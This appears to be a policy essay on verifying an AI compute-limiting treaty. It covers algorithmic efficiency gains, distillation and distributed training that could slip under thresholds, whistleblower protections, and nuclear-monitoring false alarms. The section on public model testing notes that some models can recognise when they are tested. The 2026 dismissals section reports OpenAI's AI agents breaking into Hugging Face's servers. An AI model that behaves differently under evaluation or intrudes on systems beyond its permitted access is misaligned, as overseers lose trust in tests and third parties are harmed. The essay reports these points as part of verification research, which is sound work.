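Satellite images, customs records and company accounts are evidence about hardware. The proposed treaties limit hardware mainly to limit what AI models can do. But how much a model can do with a given amount of hardware depends on software, which can improve without a new building or a shipment of chips.

This leads to a common argument against relying on a fixed compute threshold:

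1. Monitors can estimate compute from outside, but not what a secret model can do.
2. A limit on compute therefore limits capability only as long as each level of capability needs about the same amount of compute.
3. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the amount needed.
4. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year, and may eventually allow the ones that the treaty's authors wanted to prevent.

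*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways software progress could defeat a treaty. A developer could train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the threshold, so the parties would have to lower it, or could train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model.

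### The amount needed for a bomb

Nuclear inspectors hardly have this problem. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture and have stood for decades.

A designer's skill does affect how much plutonium a weapon needs. In the mid-1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the plutonium figure was much too high, because an expert could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg. But that eightfold difference is between a cautious allowance for a beginner and the best work of an experienced weapons laboratory, and physical limits allow little further reduction. If the compute needed for an AI capability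 falls threefold a year, it falls eightfold in less than two years, and nobody knows how far it can fall.

### A threshold after three years

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after three years it is:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for the first amount and three and a half months for the second. Such a site draws about 1 MW and is hard to spot from outside.

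The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training, in which a model learns from its main body of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

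Newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects several and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from post-training. One of the studies it covers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates sixfold by its main method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks only at models from 2023 to 2025 and puts the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold.

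Two groups ran their own experiments and got lower rates: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The table applies each rate to the example above.

| Estimate | Fall per year (range) | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold (1.49–1.65) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
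| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold (1.5–64) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2–50) | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2–50) | 10²³ | 3 days |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.4 × 10²² to 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 17 hours to 19 minutes |

The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with updated data. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation and Epoch AI's is an 80 per cent interval.

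The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with methods and datasets that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. They expect their rate to understate progress in larger models, because some methods help only at scale. They also found that better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, compared with 3.7-fold for better model design.

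MIRI's figure describes how quickly followers catch up with an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, which is probably the more relevant rate for a small hidden site. But such estimates can be too high if the efficient models learned from the output of stronger ones, because analysts usually count only the efficient model's compute. According to Epoch AI, some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find fast progress. Ho concedes that one of his estimates could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software.

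Threefold a year therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption, though the true rate could easily be higher. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the requirement falls by almost three-quarters in three years. The highest and lowest proposed thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand. Software progress would cover that gap in a little over six years at threefold a year, and in three years at tenfold a year.

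DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, five months after Meta's Llama 3.1, and took less than a tenth as much compute to train. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it performed at least as well. The limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would have forbidden Llama 3.1 and allowed DeepSeek-V3. The two companies chose very different designs, so the comparison doesn't measure yearly progress, and some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures.

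### Ideas that fit on eight chips

A cap on compute might also slow progress in software, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware and total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight or fewer H100s. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in three and a half hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model among processors, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

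This is a difficulty for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Half the innovations would have needed no more than half that allowance. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants limits on research as well as compute, but the data behind the conclusion are public.

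The count omits failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so progress took more computing power than the count shows. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully, so they might need less computing power than the papers report.

Innovations that needed real training runs also required more resources over time, with compute growing about 2.5-fold a year and hardware about twofold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A strict cap would then have more effect than it would have had on the innovations in Barnett's list, but outsiders would still struggle to find a cluster of that size.

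### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' findings are more encouraging for monitors. Ho and colleagues had found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of that gain. They removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including others from the published literature, the total was still less than a factor of 100.

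Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The group extrapolated that, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the first reduced the compute needed 352-fold and the second 3.7-fold, out of a total reduction of 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce it only 20-fold.

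If this pattern holds, a small hidden site benefits less from new algorithms than a large one does. Researchers also need large clusters to find out which ideas are useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. The need for large clusters would make anyone trying to advance frontier AI easier to detect.

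But a "large" run in this study is too small to be visible from space. Sixteen H100s could complete 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 23 days, so a cluster that fits in an office cupboard could already get the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Their result helps outside monitors only if future algorithms need far larger runs.

The experiments are too small to settle this. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their data on published models and found it negligible.

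*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms favoured large runs but suggests a reason the pattern might not hold. Developers may have found such algorithms because they were building ever larger clusters and wanted methods that suited them. A cap would give them a strong incentive to look for methods that work well in small runs. This seems plausible, so evidence from a period of rapid growth may be a poor guide to behaviour under a treaty.

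### Capability without a large new site

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that this helped early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training efficiency would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current training thresholds do not capture this improvement at all. If dangerous abilities needed a great deal of such computation, only large clusters could supply it, and Barnett observes that a treaty would already cover those clusters. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that the amount of computation needed for a given result will fall here too.

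Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and needed only 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. A threshold that counts only the student's training would miss the much larger run that trained the teacher. Distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, since the student learns from the teacher.

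OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Epoch AI suggests that distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but that it does not fully explain why Chinese developers are catching up. Outsiders can't easily judge how much distillation contributed, because much of the evidence is in the American companies' private customer records.

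Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, spreads its abilities even more directly. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Adapting the model through further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer that gives away a model still has it, unlike a state that gives away 8 kg of plutonium. Anyone can see a public release, but nobody can verify afterwards that every copy has been deleted.

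Finally, a developer can divide one training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool chips over the internet. Companies that do this pose a modest problem for monitors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how to spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 American sites, with 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre, for less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Even the smallest site would draw 300 MW, so satellites could find all of them, but an analyst who assessed each site separately would underestimate the run's size.

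Training over the internet is much harder because ordinary connections are slow. Developers reduce the communication needed by running each group of chips separately for many steps before combining the results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

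That is reassuring for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not for one of 10²⁴. The largest active network Epoch AI found could have passed 10²⁴ in 13 days. It was public and therefore easy to notice, but a government could use the same methods in secret. If it put 16 H100s in each of 100 offices, no office would exceed the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. Together, the offices could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single site. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one group of chips to eight wasted about a third of the compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, the 100 offices would need about six weeks.

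Barnett suggests that the parties could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower limit would make the search for chips more intrusive, and a competent government might disguise the traffic.

### Checking a ban on research

If software progress keeps eroding the threshold, a treaty could try to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but does not settle which research the ban should cover. It lists 28 mechanisms for governments, some of which would only help prevent violations. The last column of the table covers what people without official powers could do.

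| Target | Number | Examples | Possible role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Receive reports and watch published research |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, tests of models | Test models that are available to the public, and explain the rules to researchers |
| Chips under monitoring | 5 | Review of training methods and data | Almost none |
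| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms and capable models secure | Almost none |

Most of the methods on the list require legal powers or access to private systems. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising way to detect secret projects, and considers automated review of code and chip use the best way to monitor declared organisations. Whistleblowing is the only one of these methods that outsiders could help with.

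They could also read what researchers publish. Scher thinks this might catch people who break the rules openly, for example for ideological reasons, and notes that the IAEA already reviews scientific literature. A drop in publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that there was a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. The same inference would be weak in AI today, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

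The number of people worth watching is fairly small. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people, or perhaps only thousands, could contribute to frontier research, which makes it harder for a government to recruit a secret team without anyone noticing. This advantage shrinks once AI systems can do most of the research. A secret project then mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model, and it involves fewer people whose disappearance from public life could reveal it.

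Testing models may be the most useful thing outsiders can do, because better software shows up in a model's performance even when it leaves no physical trace. Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the resulting model performs as well as earlier ones that took 10²⁵. Either the declaration is false or the developer has better algorithms or data, and if the treaty restricts that research, both possibilities call for an inspection. Scher cautions that such results can justify only further investigation, since researchers cannot predict performance precisely and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Outsiders also cannot test a model that its owner keeps secret.

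Public tests could also help the parties decide when to lower the threshold, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. But the lower the threshold, the more small sites could violate it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking new chips and controlling known data centres would remain workable for longer.

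## Insiders who report violations

A site too small for satellites to detect still needs people to run it, and any of them could report it. Much of Joseph Rotblat's plan for a world without nuclear weapons relied on that possibility.

### A legal duty to report

Rotblat proposed that every member state's own law include a right and duty to report violations, so that telling an international authority about a secret weapons project would no longer count as treason. He expected people to speak up because a hidden arsenal needs many specialists, and because the public associates nuclear war with the end of civilisation.

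As evidence, he cited a poll that the American Institute of Public Opinion and its partners carried out in six countries in 1958. In every country, a clear majority favoured a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of respondents said they would report an attempt themselves. Across the six countries, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else.

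Respondents faced no punishment for their answers, so the poll could not show how many would risk prison to report a violation. All six countries were also democracies. Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples. If the pollsters questioned 6,000 people in total, 90 would be scientists and engineers, and the 84 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about eight points. Portnoy also doubted that a legal duty would add much. People caught between a law that requires them to report and a government that wants them to stay silent would probably do nothing.

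Rotblat conceded that reporting would work less well in a dictatorship, and took Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would treat the refusal as a sign that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

Expecting insiders to report violations at a monitoring office seems too hopeful, because the secret police can watch the door. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, talked to UN inspectors in 1995, but only after fleeing to Jordan. His defection prompted Iraq to hand over a large collection of weapons documents. He returned to Iraq the next year, and members of his clan killed him within days.

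Rotblat also worried about hoaxes, since a guilty government could send false reports to discredit the system. He suggested that the authority ignore anonymous reports, verify each reporter's identity before acting, and perhaps penalise deliberate lies. But a rule against anonymous reports would discourage the people with the most to fear from reporting.

Portnoy found an existing body that could sort good reports from bad, the European Commission of Human Rights. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 per cent without asking the accused government for comment. For arms control, however, Portnoy wanted to pass reports to a rival power to compare with its own intelligence, which would make the scientists who wrote them look very much like spies.

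### Vanunu and Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. In October 1986, Britain's Sunday Times published his account of an underground plant that separated plutonium. Outsiders already suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons but knew little about how many it had.

Vanunu's figures implied an output of about 40 kg of plutonium a year. A 25 MW reactor, roughly what Israel had admitted to, could make only about 8 kg a year at 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. Either the reactor was much more powerful than Israel had said, or Vanunu's figure was too high. The newspaper's experts concluded that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. Most later independent estimates are lower, at around 90, so the output figure or the experts' extrapolation from it was probably too high. Vanunu's photographs of the plant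 were much stronger evidence than his numbers.

Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors and convicted him of treason and espionage. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 he could not leave the country or speak to foreigners without permission.

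No law protected him. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret he revealed was not a treaty violation, and no international body had a duty to receive his report or shelter him. Rotblat's clause would have helped him only if Israel had accepted it.

The case also gives a very rough idea of how rarely people speak. According to The Sunday Times, only about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees could enter the underground plant. If that many people worked there for 20 years, there was one public disclosure in 3,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. A secret project known to 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within three years, and one known to 100 people about 10 per cent. A single case cannot establish a rate, and better protection for insiders would presumably raise it.

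According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser proposed the "Rotblat clause", but negotiators left it out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They did so even though no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks and none of the governments involved had an arsenal of its own to expose.

### Who would know about a secret AI project

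Rotblat's premise is weaker for AI, because a large training run can involve fewer people than a nuclear weapons programme. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors, and training V3 used more than three times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. Portnoy saw a similar problem with a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Thousands of people would know about a secret build-up of missiles, but a small group of scientists and politicians could assemble three or four warheads.

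AI systems will probably reduce the number further, since Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

People who work on a project may also not realise that it breaks the rules. Portnoy made this point about the V-2 rocket, whose 80,000 parts came from workers who might each know about only one part. A technician who replaces faulty servers may not know what the chips are computing. Requiring large clusters to be registered would help, because the technician, an electrician or a guard would only need to find out that the site was not on the register to recognise a violation.

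AI companies have also used contracts to keep employees quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

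The letter also shows that AI companies are more open than Dimona was. Their employees often move to competitors, taking what they know with them, and sometimes criticise their old employers in public. A government running a secret project could impose much stricter secrecy, but it would probably have to recruit from the same small group of researchers.

### Protections in late 2026

California's SB 53 has whistleblower rules specifically for people who work on frontier AI, and the European Union has a reporting channel for violations of its AI Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

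| Place | Who can report with protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, or managers and colleagues who can act on the report |
| California | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids it | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues who can act on the report |
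| European Union | People with a work connection to the company, if EU law governs their contract | Violations of the AI Act | The AI Office of the European Commission |
| United States (federal) | Private employees in certain fields, such as finance | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud | Depends on the law |

California's protection for people who report dangers is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for such risks. A California Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the bill, although LawAI points out that companies often use contractors to test their models for dangers.

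Companies may not use contracts to stop the responsible employees from going to the authorities, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof can shift to the company, which matters because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. The law also exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, so outside monitors would not normally see them.

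The EU's system handles anonymous reports better than Rotblat's did. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox through which officials can ask anonymous senders follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials have 14 working days to tell the sender whether the case falls within their powers, and normally three months to report what they have done.

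Legal protection against retaliation for these reports was due to begin on 2 August 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the protection depends on having a contract under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract could therefore use the tool but would have to rely on its confidentiality for protection.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, with no 50-casualty threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals.

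### Rewards and asylum

Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a model. The SEC gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An employee of an AI company could already qualify by showing that the company had misled its investors, but not by reporting only that a model is dangerous.

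The formula would not work well with small fines. If California applied it to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. If the EU applied it to its maximum fine for Anthropic, about $1.4 billion, the whistleblower would get at least $140 million. A reward that large would probably persuade more people to report, but Rotblat feared that rewards would also encourage false reports.

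A reward is harder to arrange when the violator is a government. In 1961 Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informer $1 million, tax-free, and get it back if the report proved wrong. Portnoy replied that it was hard to see how anyone could deliver the money, or protect the informer's right to leave, against the will of a hostile government.

Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as some plans from around 1960 did. This answers part of Portnoy's objection, but only for people who can leave their country. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the obvious refuge would often be the other country, and whistleblowers who went there could easily be portrayed as defectors by their own government.

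### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that three senators were working on an AI safety bill largely because of his resignation. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

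These cases show that people at leading companies will give up their jobs to warn the public, and that politicians may listen. But as reported, neither warning revealed a secret data centre or an undisclosed training run. A monitor needs specific facts like these, and an employee takes a greater legal risk by disclosing them than by criticising the company in general terms.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is better evidence about that risk. The company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the researchers handled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, published by 1 October 2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts.

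According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how the company's AI agents broke into the servers of another firm, Hugging Face, in July. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its commercial interests, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done wrong.

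Outsiders do not know what was shared, so they cannot tell which account is right. Either way, colleagues have reason to be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. SB 53 would not necessarily protect them, because its list of permitted recipients does not include newspapers or private organisations such as METR and Epoch AI.

### Reporting a broken treaty

All these warnings and laws concern safety or existing legal duties. No treaty sets the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, so an engineer who knows that a company has completed a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice that limit, has no violation to report. The nearest equivalent is in the EU, where an insider could tell the AI Office that a developer did not notify it of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

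If a treaty existed, a violation might be easier to report than a safety concern. An employee who warns of a catastrophic risk has to judge whether a model could contribute to dozens of deaths, and experts may disagree. The operator's logs, however, can show whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a tip that gave only an address would be useful, because analysts are much better at measuring a known site than at finding a hidden one.

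The main difficulty is finding someone to report to. A national regulator could take a report about a company that broke the treaty without its government's knowledge, but if the government was behind the violation, the whistleblower would be reporting to the culprit. California's law illustrates the problem because it directs reports to state and federal authorities and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

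Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with its own technical body and include whistleblowers among the means of verifying it. Until such a body exists, someone inside a secret government AI project could turn to that government, a foreign government or the press. Going to a foreign government could lead to an espionage charge, and Vanunu spent 18 years in prison after going to the press.

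## False alarms and how they were corrected

A false alarm is a public claim of a violation or secret activity that turns out to be wrong or unsupported. It can come from insiders or from people who study satellite images and earthquake records. Some false alarms start with a false reading, in which an analyst misidentifies what an image or instrument recorded. Others start with a wrong inference, in which the analyst reads the evidence correctly but draws a mistaken conclusion. Still others are planted claims, made by someone who knows they are false, or overstated headlines that present a guess as a finding. The remedies differ by type, since a sharper image can correct a false reading but not a claim based on a forged letter.

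### A film set and an earthquake

In June 2021 Fox News reported suspicious activity near Sanjarian, a site where Iran had carried out tests for its nuclear weapons programme in 2002 and 2003. A satellite image from January showed a covering over dug-up ground about 100 metres away. Analysts at a firm called The Intel Lab, helped by a consultant to the Institute for Science and International Security, thought Iran was hiding something. Within days a spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations replied that the images showed the set of a television series, and footage of the filming proved him right.

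The same institute had correctly identified Natanz in 2002. In *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, Albright and Burkhard (2021) admitted that the institute had not vetted the report well enough and that the claim of camouflage needed correcting. They also asked whether the filming might itself have been a cover-up, though they had little evidence beyond a blurred background in one scene. Such suspicion is hard to disprove, because an innocent explanation can be taken as a further sign of deceit. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a "clandestineness" narrative among outside monitors, in which anything hidden counts as a threat.

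In 1997 outsiders corrected a false alarm that officials had raised. On 16 August seismographs recorded a small shock, of about magnitude 3.5, in the region of Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and by the end of the month officials were telling reporters that Russia might have tested a nuclear weapon.

Independent seismologists, including Lynn Sykes and Paul Richards of Columbia University, examined records from openly available stations. They used the waves' arrival times to locate the shock under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. The shear waves were also strong relative to the pressure waves, which is more typical of an earthquake than an explosion. A weaker shock followed from almost the same place about four hours later, which was consistent with an aftershock.

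In early November, after consulting outside experts, the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. It still would not say for certain that the event was an earthquake. The correction took more than 11 weeks, even though the data were public and the seismologists knew exactly what to look for.

### A cotton mill with a suspicious layout

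IAEA investigators suspected that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had an unidentified customer, so they searched satellite images of the Middle East. A Kuwaiti newspaper had claimed in 2006 that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in the city of Hasakah. The investigators correctly saw that the largest industrial complex there resembled the enrichment plant the network had designed for Libya. It had a big hall and three smaller buildings in almost exactly the same arrangement, and the covered car parks were also similar.

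The Associated Press reported this on 1 November 2011, citing two unnamed people. Its story, published by CBS News as *U.N. probes possible Syria-Pakistan nuclear ties*, said that the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear work. But it called the coincidence unlikely and said Syria might have been pursuing uranium as well as plutonium. The Independent strengthened this to "a strong possibility". The match also impressed Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at what is now the Middlebury Institute, at first. He wrote on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2011), "Suddenly, however, this all makes sense."

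One of the blog's readers pointed out that the mill was supposed to have had East German machines, so Germans should be able to check. Paul-Anton Krüger of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung took manufacturers' names from photographs on the mill's website and started phoning. He eventually reached Jürgen Grobe, the project's chief engineer, who said he had built the mill.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), Grobe supervised the work from 1981 to 1984. The hall held more than 75,000 spindles, and the three smaller buildings stored raw cotton, polyester and the finished product. An American Landsat image confirmed that the complex existed by May 1984. Khan's first known approach to a foreign customer was in January of that year, long after construction had begun.

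The Associated Press published Grobe's account in the article *Engineer* about a week after its first story, though the article gave 1981 as the year the mill was finished. An unnamed diplomat said investigators still wanted to visit. The IAEA declined to comment. It had never mentioned the mill in its reports, so it had no public claim to withdraw.

### The door at Lavizan-3

On 24 February 2015, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a nuclear deal, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) announced it had found a secret enrichment site in Tehran. The NCRI, the exile group that had exposed Natanz, called the new site Lavizan-3 and said Iran had been testing advanced centrifuges there since 2008. Fox News described four underground halls, reached by a lift and a 650-foot tunnel, and a smuggled photograph of a lead-lined door.

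The group wanted the talks to continue only if the IAEA could inspect the site immediately. US Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that officials already knew of the facility but that nobody had shown it to be nuclear. He added that such questions would have to be resolved as the talks went on (The Washington Times, 2015).

*Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015) checked the claim against satellite images. There was no substation or high-voltage line. Winter images showed no patches of melted snow, which warm air from underground halls should have caused. The ground above the supposed halls had looked the same since 2004. Lead in the door would have served little purpose, since paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium emits.

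The points about electricity and truck tunnels are weaker, because a small research laboratory needs much less electricity than an enrichment plant and, as Baxter conceded, might also manage without the tunnels. The undisturbed ground is stronger evidence. Lewis and Krüger also found a recent visitor to the site who confirmed Iran's description of it as a place that makes identity documents. A visitor might not notice an underground hall, but together with the images this account is good evidence against the claim.

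The group did not withdraw it. A website had reported that the photograph of the door came from an Iranian manufacturer's site. In a reply reposted as *iran regimes hysteric reaction to ncri* (2015), the group said the manufacturer had made the door for Lavizan-3 and that the group's sources had obtained the picture before the company posted it online.

None of this shows who invented the story or whether the group believed it. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) suggested that the information behind an earlier claim by the group's main member organisation might have come from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. Lavizan-3 therefore looks like a planted claim, but nobody has proved that it was. The letters describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq are a clearer example, because the IAEA showed in March 2003 that they were forgeries.

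### Three thousand warheads

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, spent three years with his students studying the tunnels in which China keeps missiles. Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft* reports that they used satellite images, blogs, military journals and a television drama. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, about ten times the usual estimates.

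The Washington Post reported on the study in November 2011. By then it had circulated among senior officials and prompted a congressional hearing, although Karber had not yet published it (AFP, *US student report points to larger China nuclear arsenal*, 2011). Karber told the Post that he didn't have "the slightest idea" how many weapons China had. One headline nevertheless described China as "hiding up to 3,000 nuclear warheads in secret tunnels".

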